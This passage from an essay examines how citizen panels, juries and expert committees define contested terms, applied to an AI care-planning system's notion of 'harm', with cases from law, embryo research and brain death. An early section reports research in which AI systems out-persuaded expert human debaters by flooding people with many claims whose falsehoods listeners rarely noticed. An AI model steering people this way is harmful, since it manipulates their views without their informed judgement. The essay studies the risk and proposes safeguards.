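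This could help a panel find where its members already agree. But the system picks statements for their expected approval, and a vague definition of "harm" may win more approval than one that settles the hard cases. The company could guard against this by asking members to rank each draft together with a list of the disputed forecasts it would flag.

### When the briefer is an AI system

The care company might also have a language model answer members' questions about the new variables, since a model can reply at any hour and explain as often as needed. But it could also steer members toward a conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about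 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also almost unable to detect falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

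Hackenburg and colleagues told the systems to persuade, and the company would presumably tell its system to inform, but the persuasive systems worked mainly by giving people information. A panel member who received 37 claims about the benefits of the narrow reading and a dozen about the others might feel well informed despite the imbalance. The systems' advantage over human persuaders was also greater among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more), and panel members would know nothing about the new variables.

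When the researchers contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the average shift in opinion from talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion but doesn't help a panel that votes the same afternoon, because the software will keep applying the rule after the panel's members have changed their minds. The company could ask them to vote again some weeks later, before it installs the rule. It could also limit the length of the system's answers, check its claims, and require it to give each candidate reading equal space. Members should also talk to one another, though the experiments tested only private conversations and so can't show how much this would help.

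### Testing whether members can use a distinction

A factual quiz can show whether members remember the briefing. One question might be whether a loss of capacity that nobody notices counts under the middle reading. A member who remembers the relevant sentence can answer yes, but may still be unable to tell which residents have lost a capacity and which have only stopped using it.

A better test would use matched pairs of new forecasts. In one pair, two women have had ready-made meals delivered for a year and haven't cooked, and neither has noticed any change in herself. The first could still make dinner if the deliveries stopped, but the second no longer could. Only the second case falls under the middle reading. Members score a point only by classifying both forecasts in a pair correctly. With 20 pairs, someone who guesses will average 5 points. Someone who has learned to associate ready-made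 meals with harm will give the same answer twice and score nothing on that pair. Several pairs should involve skills that the briefing never mentioned, such as driving or handling money, so that members can't rely on similarity to an example they remember.

Care specialists would prepare the answers independently and discard any pair they disagreed about. The test question should be whether the middle reading covers a case, not whether the case is harmful, because a member may understand a definition perfectly and still reject it.

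To find out what helps, the company could randomly assign people to four conditions. The first group would get nothing, the second a briefing and several hours to study it alone, the third the same briefing and a discussion of the same length, and the fourth a discussion with experts present. Everyone would take the quiz and the pairs test alone, then again a month later. Each condition with discussion needs many small groups rather than one large one, because people who talk to each other pick up the same mistakes. If some groups average 17 points and others 3, discussion has spread both the right idea and a wrong one, and the overall average of 10 would not show this.

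Suppose people who study the briefing alone score 90% on the quiz but get only 6 of the 20 pairs right. They have memorised the definition without learning to use it. If people who discuss the briefing get 14 pairs right, the discussion was probably worth the expense.

Each group would then write the rule in its own words, and people who had not attended would take the pairs test using only that text. If members average 16 points and these outsiders 7, much of what the members learned is missing from the text. The developers would have the same difficulty as the outsiders, because the written rule is all they can put into the software.

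## How courts divide interpretation between judges and juries

Courts also have to apply written rules to cases nobody foresaw. Where they use juries, they leave part of this work to ordinary citizens, who hear witnesses and experts and decide whether a contested word fits the facts.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

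Hart thought that every rule has doubtful cases, because inventions and natural processes keep producing things that share only some features with the standard cases. Logic can't settle these cases. Before a judge can deduce that a rule against vehicles forbids toy cars, someone has to "take the responsibility of deciding" whether "vehicle" covers toys. Hart allowed that such a decision can still be sound, and that its soundness seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

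Clear cases can cause trouble as well as doubtful ones. For the care company, the clear cases seem to be the 890 forecasts on which all three readings of "harm" agree, and the doubtful ones the other 110. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, in which Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the people who made the rule wanted to keep it out.

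The 40 forecasts flagged under every reading could include cases like the truck. Physiotherapy after a fall hurts, so it would count as harm even under the narrow reading, but few people want the system to avoid it. A panel that saw only the disputed forecasts would miss such cases.

### Who defines the word

In a jury trial, the judge usually says what a legal term means and the jury decides whether the facts fall under it. If a customer slips on a wet floor and sues the shop, the judge tells the jury that the shop had to take reasonable care, meaning roughly the care a sensible person would take in its position. The jury then decides whether mopping once an hour was enough. Since the definition doesn't specify how often a shop should mop, the jury has to judge what people may expect of a shop as well as what happened.

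The U.S. Supreme Court's *Markman v. Westview Instruments, Inc.* (1996) concerned a word that left much less room for interpretation. Markman owned a patent on a computer system that tracks clothes through a dry cleaner's. A patent's claims are the sentences that define what others may not make or sell without permission. One of Markman's claims covered a system that can "maintain an inventory total". Westview sold dry cleaners a system that tracked invoices and transaction totals but not clothes. Whether Westview had infringed the patent depended partly on whether an "inventory" had to include the clothes.

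The jury heard a witness for Markman explain the claim and found that Westview had infringed the patent. The trial judge then ruled that "inventory" meant both cash and articles of clothing and gave judgment for Westview. Markman complained that the judge had replaced the jury's interpretation with a different one. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the judgment, ruling that judges interpret patent claims even when the parties need experts to explain the terms.

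Once the judge had defined the word, the jury had nothing left to decide. A lay panel could likewise have no real influence on the outcome if engineers defined "harm" as whatever raises certain variables and asked the panel only whether a particular resident met that definition.

### The reasons in *Markman*

The Court began with history because the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury as it stood in 1791. It found no established practice of juries defining patent terms, and some evidence that judges at the time interpreted written documents themselves. There is no comparable history of judges or juries interpreting value terms in AI systems.

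The Court's next reason was skill. A term in a patent has to make sense alongside everything else in the patent, so an expert may propose a convincing definition that the rest of the document rules out. The Court thought a judge was more likely than a jury to notice the conflict, because judges interpret documents for a living. It acknowledged that jurors are good at assessing how a witness behaves, sensing why people act as they do, and reflecting the standards of their community, but it considered these abilities much less important for patents.

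For "harm", they are probably more important than skill in reading documents. Whether the woman who stopped cooking welcomed the ready-made meals, or accepted them to save her daughter trouble, is a question about why people act as they do. Legal training would still be useful for checking a panel's definition against a company's rules. The rules may use "harm" in a dozen places, and a lawyer could point out that the definition makes one of the rules absurd, while leaving the decision to the panel.

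The Court gave uniformity as a separate reason. If one jury read "inventory" broadly and another read it narrowly, manufacturers could not know what they were allowed to build. Later courts tend to follow a judge's interpretation as precedent, but a jury's finding does not bind a new defendant.

This reason applies strongly to AI, since two residents with the same forecast should get the same answer. But it supports only making the decision once. Juries reach inconsistent answers because every trial has a new jury. A company that asks one panel and applies its rule everywhere will treat similar cases the same way, whoever sits on the panel. The inconsistency would return if every care company held its own panel, or if a new panel started from scratch with each new model.

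The justices expressly left open whether other kinds of cases should follow the same pattern, so even in American law *Markman* does not establish a general rule that experts define words.

### How often judges and juries agree

It is hard to measure how well juries apply the law, because in most trials nobody knows the correct verdict. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided the cases that their juries heard. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, partly repeated the study in four American courts. The table shows both sets of results, with hung juries counted half as convictions and half as acquittals.

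| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because both convict most defendants. In the later study, judges would have convicted in 81% of trials and juries convicted in 68%. If each had convicted at random at these rates, they would have agreed about 61% of the time (0.81 × 0.68 + 0.19 × 0.32).

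Judges and juries also disagreed more often in the harder cases. When the judge thought the evidence for conviction was strong, they disagreed in 16 of 113 trials (14%). When the judge thought it was medium, they disagreed in 45 of 149 (30%), and in 35 of those the jury was more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements, which suggests that jurors weren't simply failing to follow the case. However, most criminal trials are about things people do to each other, and the care system's variables may be much harder to follow.

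Values explain many of the disagreements between judges and juries. According to the encyclopedia article *Jury*, 34% of the disagreements in Kalven and Zeisel's study were about the facts alone, 21% were about values alone, and 45% were about both. Some juries, for example, preferred a wider right of self-defence than the law allowed. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes Kalven and Zeisel's explanation that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values outside the law. Acting on such values may be a fault in a criminal trial, where jurors are supposed to apply the law as it is, but a company that asks a panel what "harm" should cover from now on wants to hear the members' values.

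Jurors may also understand a legal term differently from the judge who explained it. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a study in which 106 judges and 25 jurors turned two standards of proof into probabilities. The judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 89%, while the jurors put it at 79%. For the civil standard, which only requires a claim to be more likely true than not, the judges gave 61% and the jurors 77%. The jurors hardly distinguished the two standards, although 25 people is a very small sample.

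Juries convict less often than judges, but they would convict more often if jurors really used a threshold of 79% and judges one of 89%. People's definition of a standard can therefore be a poor guide to how they apply it. The care company should compare any definition its panel writes with the panel's decisions on particular forecasts.

### Instructions and expert evidence

Jurors misunderstand instructions partly because the instructions are badly written. In 1979, Charrow and Charrow ran the first experiment on the language of standard jury instructions and found that complicated wording caused more misunderstanding than complicated law, according to an article in The Jury Expert. California later rewrote its instructions for civil trials in plain English. *Tackling Legalese* (2014) quotes the 2003 version of a warning about witnesses: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what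 they remember."

The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* reviews eight ways of helping jurors, and separates those that improve memory from those that help people apply a legal test. Taking notes mainly helps jurors remember the evidence. Written instructions help them remember and repeat the law, but the evidence that they deepen understanding is mixed. Explaining the law before jurors hear the evidence improves both memory and comprehension, with no sign that it makes them decide too early. The newer "route to verdict" gives jurors a series of questions that leads them through the legal test in order. The better studies suggest that it does more than written instructions to help people apply the test.

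One experiment in the review shows why the distinction matters. Horowitz and ForsterLee showed 195 people an hour-long reconstruction of a civil trial with four plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' claims differed in legally relevant ways, so there was a correct answer about how much each should receive. Jurors with a full transcript remembered the evidence better than those without one, but their juries were no better at reaching the correct answer. Juries whose members had taken notes were better at reaching it.

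Dann and colleagues tested 480 mock jurors on DNA evidence. Taking notes did not improve the jurors' understanding, although 92% of those who took notes said they found it helpful. If a panel said it understood the engineers, that would therefore be weak evidence that it did.

The Scottish Government review warns that a method that works in a simplified trial may fail in a longer and more complicated one. Even so, the care company could easily use a route to verdict. For the middle reading, it might ask whether the resident can do something now, whether she will still be able to do it after a year on the plan, and whether the plan caused the change. Developers could also turn these questions into a software rule more easily than a paragraph about "serious" loss of capacity. But whoever writes the questions has a good deal of power. For example, if the first question is whether the resident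 has noticed any loss, the woman who stopped cooking is excluded at once.

### Courts for AI systems

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a court for AI. The proposal builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, or constitution. The public would help draft the constitution, and developers would have to use it to train every advanced model in the country. Anyone who believed a system had violated the constitution could sue. The AI Court would decide the case and add its ruling to a public collection of precedents.

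Developers would then use the collection to train new models. For example, if the court ruled against a lending system that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, later models could learn from that case to avoid similar discrimination. A model could also cite the precedents it relied on, and people could argue that those precedents did not apply or that the court decided them wrongly.

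Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and accepts that it suits new models better than ones already in use, because developers can't constantly retrain a model and precedents take time to collect. If the care company replaced its model every few months, a ruling might arrive after the model that caused the dispute was no longer in use.

A court that waits for complaints would also hear the wrong cases. The woman who stopped cooking has not noticed a loss, and the man who came to like company is glad of the change, so neither is likely to sue. Most of the cases collected would be about broken hips, on which the three readings already agree. Abiri expects organisations and social movements to bring many of the cases, and a charity for older people might bring the woman's and the man's if it could see the forecasts.

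In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI models already resemble judges, since both carry patterns from past cases to new ones. Researchers who try to make AI systems act on human values therefore face legal theory's old problem of how to bind a powerful decision-maker in situations the rules did not anticipate. Caputo compares Constitutional AI with the work of Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should interpret past decisions through the principles that best justify them. He compares training on example cases with the work of Cass Sunstein, who emphasises that judges reason by analogy and can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

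Sunstein's approach could help a divided panel. Members who would never agree on a definition of harm might still agree about 30 particular forecasts, and the company could train its system on those. But as Caputo notes, several rules may fit the same precedents equally well, and the decision-maker then has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. All three readings would fit the panel's rulings on the 890 agreed forecasts, however many it made. If the panel also decides that losing the ability to cook is a harm, that excludes only the narrow reading. To choose between the middle and broad readings, the panel has to rule on a case like that of the man who came to like company.

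The company would also have to record the rulings in a form it could still use after the model changes. If it stored them as values of the current variables, it would have to translate every precedent when the variables changed. Judges describe the facts of a case largely in ordinary language, and the company could describe what happened to the resident in the same way.

### One verdict and thousands of plans

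A jury's verdict decides one case, whereas a reading of "harm" applies to every plan the system drafts. If a jury wrongly finds that a shop took too little care, only that shop pays, and another jury may make the opposite mistake. Suppose the system drafts 20,000 plans a year and 5% of them, as in the developers' sample, depend on the choice between the narrow and the middle reading. A wrong choice would then affect 1,000 plans a year, all in the same direction.

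The company could try to stay closer to a jury system by having the software apply the agreed core and send each doubtful plan to a small group of citizens. At 110 doubtful forecasts per 1,000, the groups would receive 2,200 plans a year. If a group can consider 20 in a day, this would take 110 days of meetings. A large company could afford that, but different groups would sometimes decide similar cases differently, and the Court worried about this lack of uniformity in *Markman*. The software would also have to recognise which plans are doubtful. It could do this wherever the three readings disagree, but it would miss cases like Fuller's truck, where the readings agree on a wrong answer.

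Courts can correct some of their mistakes because the losing side knows it has lost and can appeal. But a resident whose plan the AI system has classed as "harmless" may never learn that there was a question about whether that word applied.

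## How embryo models and brain death were classified

Twice in the past sixty years, medical science has produced something that an important word did not clearly fit. Ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, and it was unclear whether "dead" covered them. Later, without fertilising an egg, biologists grew structures from stem cells that look and behave partly like human embryos. Lay people had a much larger part in deciding how to classify these embryo models than in deciding whether the patients were dead.

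### Structures that resemble embryos

A human embryo normally begins when a sperm fertilises an egg. Within a week the egg has divided into a hollow ball of cells that can implant in the womb. At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the body's future head-to-tail axis. Until then, the embryo can split into twins.

Researchers make stem cell-based embryo models without fertilising an egg, by growing stem cells in conditions where the cells organise themselves. The stem cells come from embryos or from reprogrammed skin or blood cells. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found in *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) that the models vary so much that they are hard to sort into types. Researchers hope to use them to study how embryos implant, or how a drug taken in pregnancy affects early development, but the models can't yet replace embryos in this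 work.

The word "embryo" used to refer to something with several features that occurred together, including origin in a fertilised egg, a certain structure, and the potential to become a baby. An embryo model can have much of the structure without the other features. Biologists can measure how closely a model matches an embryo, which helps with the translation question, but the measurements don't show how close the match must be for the model to count as an embryo.

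### A number everyone could count to

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new technology. The committee reported in 1984. Its members declined to say when life or personhood begins, because they thought such questions look factual but mix facts with moral judgements. Instead, they went straight to the weight question of how people ought to treat an embryo, without first agreeing on the meaning of "life" or "person". They recommended giving embryos some legal protection but letting scientists study them for up to 14 days.

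Warnock admitted that the 14-day limit was partly arbitrary. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she defended it by saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". Parliament put the rule into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which requires research to stop 14 days after fertilisation or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has fostered.

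The rule was also easy to obey because, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out, until recently nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. Now researchers destroy embryos on day 14 only because the law requires it, and the pressure to change the rule has grown. The British regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. But the 14-day limit still has support. The Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, and the new law still set a 14-day limit, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reported.

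The British limit has therefore lasted 36 years among people who never agreed about what an embryo is. The care company could try something similar. A panel that can't agree on whether losing the ability to cook is "harm" might still agree that someone should check every three months whether the resident can still make a meal.

But a rule like this depends on the facts its drafters had in mind. An embryo model has no moment of fertilisation to count from. Some models also skip the early stages, and after a few days in the dish they have features that an embryo develops in its third week. A 14-day limit would let researchers grow such models well past the stage at which they must stop growing an embryo.

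British judges have already dealt with a similar gap. The 1990 Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Cloning involves no fertilisation, because scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. An anti-abortion campaigner argued that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act, and in 2001 a High Court judge agreed. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Act covered them. The judges relied on the law's purpose. Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and they did not believe it would have left out cloned ones if it had known about them. A later court might treat advanced embryo models the same way.

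### Seventy people discuss embryos

In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research consortium, commissioned a public dialogue on embryo research, with money from Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme for such dialogues. It involved 70 people and more than 15 hours of activities (Babraham Institute, 2023). The participants met scientists, regulators, ethicists and people with experience of infertility or miscarriage. The organisers recruited both supporters and opponents of embryo research so that campaigners would not dominate.

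*Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023), written by Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the dialogue, reports that participants began with little knowledge and that most had never heard of the 14-day rule. Nobody gave them a fixed list of options, and by the end many supported some extension of the rule, provided that regulation stayed strict.

The two largest groups, each of 21 people, reached different conclusions. People in the southern group were more likely to favour small steps, such as an extra three or four days followed by a review. More people in the northern group wanted to consider 28 days, partly because the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord has closed by then, which would give the rule a biological marker like the primitive streak. With only one group in each region, the difference could reflect regional views or the influence of a few persuasive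 members. A company that held a single panel on "harm" would not find out whether a second panel would have decided differently.

Some of those who favoured 28 days did so partly because they thought researchers preferred it. Braisby and Hanlon found the same deference in about half of their participants, but here it concerned how far research should go. Researchers know more than anyone else about what could be learned after day 14, but they also have an interest in where the limit is set.

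Participants said most about the embryo's status when they talked about life. One Catholic said that life begins at conception. Another, who had been through two rounds of IVF, saw the early embryo as a "precursor to life". A Muslim participant said that the soul arrives on day 42 and did not want research to go beyond that day. They disagreed about when something becomes a life, although they had heard the same biology and nobody doubted that they were discussing embryos. Some drew a time limit directly from their answer.

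Embryo models were new to almost all participants. Opinions ranged from seeing a model as the same as a human embryo to seeing it as "biological material" similar to DNA. Many participants wanted regulation either way. They worried that scientists might keep models growing long after 14 days or even create an alternative form of human life.

The dialogue gives limited evidence about how people apply the word "embryo", because Hopkins Van Mil did not set out to analyse participants' language and recommended that others do so. The firm did notice some effects of wording. "Basic science" meant little to participants, and "blue sky research" worked better. Some found the presentations cold, and one objected that a speaker had talked about the embryo as a mere pinprick, taking what was presumably a description of its size as a judgement about its importance.

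### Thirty-eight people discuss embryo models

The second dialogue, in January 2024, was about the models themselves. Cambridge Reproduction, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, commissioned it with the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity. The two organisations were writing a voluntary code of practice for research on embryo models because no law clearly covered that research. The questions listed in Cambridge Reproduction's *SCBEM public dialogue* include what people hoped for from the research, what limits it should have, and whether the draft code met their concerns, but not whether a model is an embryo.

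The 38 participants, who had nine hours for the whole subject, discussed how embryo models resemble embryos and how they differ. Cambridge Reproduction reported tension over how equivalent the two are. Most participants felt that the models are different enough not to raise the same moral concerns and should have separate rules.

No British dialogue is known to have come closer to a ruling than this. But "different enough" here is mainly about how to treat the models. Someone could think that a model is an unusual kind of embryo that deserves less protection than others, or that it is not an embryo but still needs strict limits. Almost all the participants wanted some limits, including clear guidance on when research should stop. They also understood why the 14-day rule would not easily apply to the models, and many preferred to decide case by case. Case-by-case decisions are sensible for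 such varied objects, but they leave a regulator or a programmer without a general rule.

The name may have influenced them too. Emma Cave, who chaired the Nuffield Council's review, writes in its foreword that scientists chose the term "stem cell-based embryo model" partly to convey that the structures are not "a human embryo". Newspapers had called the same structures "synthetic embryos" the year before. A person who spends nine hours discussing "embryo models" may find it natural to conclude that they aren't embryos, just as a model aeroplane isn't an aeroplane, though the conclusion could still be right.

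A similar quarrel arose in the 1980s, when some scientists began to call an embryo in its first 14 days a "pre-embryo". Opponents of embryo research accused them of trying to win the argument by changing the vocabulary, and the 1990 Act did not adopt the term. To test for this kind of influence, the care company could split the panel in half, as it would to test for order effects, and describe the man who comes to like company as a case of "adjustment" to one half and "altered preferences" to the other.

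### The experts' answer

The Nuffield Council appointed its expert group in March 2024. According to the Science Media Centre, the Council published the review on 27 November. All nine people in the group, including an observer from the regulator, were professionals in law, science, medicine, ethics or regulation. One of them, the biologist Kathy Niakan, chaired Cambridge Reproduction. The group read the public dialogues, but its own members made the recommendations.

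The group preferred that the law treat embryo models and embryos as distinct "for regulatory purposes". They argued that regulating models as embryos would be inappropriate and burdensome, and might not target the models that raise real concerns. They were revising a word for a purpose, as Haslanger describes, and did not claim to have discovered that a model isn't an embryo. They accepted that scientists may one day make models that function exactly like embryos, and said that society would then have to debate the matter again.

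Australia's regulator, by contrast, decided that one kind of model, which scientists in Melbourne had made from reprogrammed skin cells, counted as an embryo under Australian law. The Nuffield Council says that this interpretation has effectively halted research on embryo models there. Scientists in Britain and Australia know the same biology, so more laboratory work would not show which country classified the models correctly. The Australian regulator had to apply the words of an existing law, while the British group could recommend new ones and consider the consequences.

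The consequences for research are a good reason to keep the categories apart, but they carry little weight with someone who believes that a model is a human life. The Nuffield group offered such a person other safeguards. It proposed a legal ban on placing a model in the womb of a woman or an animal. For the time being, it also wanted the code of practice to rule out three things:

- models that have the capacity for pain or awareness;
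- models that researchers grow to find out whether gestation outside the body is feasible;
- models of late-stage embryos that researchers have genetically altered to avoid pain or awareness.

The last of these closes a loophole. If the only rule were that models must not feel pain, a researcher could remove their capacity for pain and continue the research. The care company's rule needs the same safeguard, because a system that must avoid "distress" could comply by recommending sedation. Experts who know what is technically possible are probably more likely than a lay panel to notice such loopholes.

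The rule about pain would make sense whether or not a model is an embryo. Some participants in the 2023 dialogue had also asked when an embryo would begin to feel pain. Experts have continued to discuss such features. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework for the research that the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed. If people can agree on which features matter, they may not need to agree on the word "embryo", though a law still has to describe what it covers.

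The experts' classification had not become law by June 2026, when the Nuffield Council was still urging the government to amend the 1990 Act. A court could decide the question before Parliament amends the Act.

### The Citizens' Summit

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics then held a Citizens' Summit on the 14-day rule, which brought together more than 100 people for four online and two in-person sessions over about two months in 2026. The council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) lists the topics participants would learn about, including embryo development, regulation, and alternatives to embryo research "such as stem cell-based embryo models".

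| | 2023 dialogue | 2024 dialogue | 2026 Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 38 | Over 100 |
| Hours | Over 15 | 9 | 25 |
| Main subject | Embryo research and the 14-day rule | Embryo models | Options for the 14-day rule |
| Commissioned by | A research consortium | A research centre and a charity | An ethics council |
| Status of embryo models | Views ranged from "same as an embryo" to "biological material" | Most thought them different enough for separate rules | Organisers presented them as an alternative to embryo research |

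The last row shows how a classification can become settled without a decision. In 2023 people disagreed about what embryo models were. Three years later the briefing presented them as an alternative to embryo research, which makes sense only if they aren't embryos, and no lay group had voted on this in between. The organisers had a practical reason to present the models this way, since the Summit was about something else. But a participant who thought some models are embryos would have had to challenge the briefing to say so.

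Participants did not vote on the 14-day rule either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* explains that the aim was to understand the public's views and priorities. A separate working group of experts would then weigh the policy options and write the final report. Another group checked the materials for balance. The Council's page about the dialogue lists the group's members, who include embryo researchers, lawyers, ethicists, an adviser on faith and the head of a fertility charity.

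To help participants consider the options, the organisers wrote nine fictional scenes set in three possible futures. In one scene, reproduced on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* page, a Christian father and daughter disagree about embryo research at the kitchen table. Listeners are asked how beliefs should shape where "we draw the line". Scenes like this might suit the care company, because a panel could hear the woman who stopped cooking talk to her daughter instead of reading a forecast about her. They also give the scriptwriter a lot of influence over which character sounds reasonable.

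The Council planned to publish the findings in summer 2026, then postponed publication to the autumn. The early results were very general. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) records that, at a meeting in April, the firm that ran the Summit reported strong agreement between its participants' values and those of people in a separate series of community discussions. Members of the oversight group asked whether any data showed that participants had changed their minds, which a Deliberative Poll would have measured. They also asked that the report include the views of people who wanted a lower limit or no limit.

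### Death with a beating heart

Franklin and colleagues used death as their example of model splintering. After ventilators came into use in the 1950s, a patient could stay warm and have a beating heart long after the brain had permanently stopped working.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed making irreversible coma "a new criterion for death". The anaesthetist Henry Beecher chaired the committee, which was made up of ten doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. It did not consult the public. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, described a patient who does not respond even to pain, does not move, cannot breathe unaided and has no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the coma, and doctors were to repeat the tests after 24 hours.

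The committee gave two reasons for a new definition of death. Patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and the old definition could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. A new definition might serve these purposes, but they don't show that the patients are dead. The committee could have argued that doctors may switch off the ventilator, and perhaps take organs with consent, even though the patient is still alive. That proposal would have raised the weight question openly, but it would have been much harder to defend in 1968. The committee instead called the patients dead, which made the moral question seem medical.

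In 1981 a presidential commission defended the idea with a better argument, that the brain coordinates the body, so without a brain the organism no longer functions as a whole. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act with the presidential commission's support. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing, or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". All the states came to accept brain death in some form.

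The definition has lasted for more than forty years, but the argument for it has weakened. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases of bodies surviving for weeks or months after a diagnosis of brain death, and in one case for more than 14 years. Such bodies can digest food and heal wounds, and some have carried pregnancies. In some patients who meet the medical tests for brain death, part of the brain still releases hormones that control the body's water balance. These patients have not lost "all functions of the entire brain", so doctors have been using a narrower definition than the act's.

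The case of Jahi McMath brought the disagreement to the public. Doctors in California declared her brain dead in December 2013, when she was 13. Her family rejected the declaration and moved her to New Jersey, where the law forbids doctors to declare brain death against a patient's religious beliefs. She was legally alive there, though still legally dead in California, until her heart stopped four and a half years later, in 2018.

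### The attempt to rewrite the law

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to revise the act. Some doctors wanted the law to list the functions they test, such as consciousness, breathing and reflexes. Some critics wanted the tests to cover the whole brain, as the act requires, and others wanted to abandon brain death. The committee also argued about whether doctors should need a family's consent before testing, and whether other states should copy New Jersey's exemption. In September 2023 the commission paused the work because agreement seemed unlikely.

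A few weeks later, several American medical societies published a new guideline that allows doctors to declare brain death even if the part of the brain that controls hormones still works. The medical standard now openly departs from the literal words of the act, though no legislature voted for the change. The care company will probably face the same temptation. If residents and families approve a definition of "harm" that proves awkward to apply, engineers can adjust the threshold on a variable without putting the definition up for discussion again.

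Blaming the doctors of 1968 for the deadlock would be unfair, because a lay panel might also have split over brain death. People disagree about whether a living body without a mind is a living person. But the doctors presented their choice as a medical discovery, so each new medical finding about brain-dead patients seems to threaten it. Warnock's 14-day limit is less vulnerable to new findings because she never claimed it was a discovery.

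### What the public understood

In 2004, more than twenty years after the Uniform Determination of Death Act, Siminoff, Burant and Youngner published a survey of 1,351 people in Ohio about brain death. More than 98% had heard the term, but only about 34% believed that a brain-dead person is legally dead.

The survey also described three patients and asked whether each one was dead. About 86% of respondents said the brain-dead patient was dead, but 57% said the same of a patient in a coma and 34% of a patient in a vegetative state, both of whom are alive by medical and legal standards. At least 43% must therefore have called both the brain-dead patient and the comatose one dead (86 + 57 − 100). These respondents agreed with doctors about the brain-dead patient but did not share the doctors' definition of death. Many of them may have been using "dead" for anyone they thought would never wake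 up.

Someone who registers as an organ donor consents to give organs after death. If she doesn't know that the law can count a body with a beating heart as dead, she may have consented to something she never imagined. Her consent is legally valid, but it is open to the same doubt as the users' approvals in Spizzirri's example.

The redefinition may not have been necessary to win support for transplants. In 2015 Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin published a survey of 1,096 Americans, who read about a patient in an irreversible coma and were told explicitly that removing the organs would cause the patient's death. About 71% thought such a donation should be legal, and 67% would want to donate in that situation. They answered online, without deliberating, nearly half a century after the Harvard report, so the results can't show what the public would have accepted in 1968. But the results do suggest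 that many people can treat whether a patient is dead and what doctors may do as separate questions.

Japan made the definition of death depend on consent. Under a 1997 law, doctors could treat a brain-dead patient as dead for organ donation only if the patient had agreed in writing and the family did not object. This accommodated people who rejected the new definition, but fewer than 100 people became donors under the rule in nearly thirteen years. Parliament then relaxed it so that the family can agree to donation if the patient left no instructions.

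The care company could likewise let residents choose which reading of "harm" applies to their own plans. Those who dislike the company's definition could choose another, but many would probably never fill in the form, so the company would still need a default. Residents would also have to choose before the plan begins, because once the man has come to like being around people, he will say that nothing was wrong with the plan that changed him.

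## Arrangements in which experts frame the question and citizens decide

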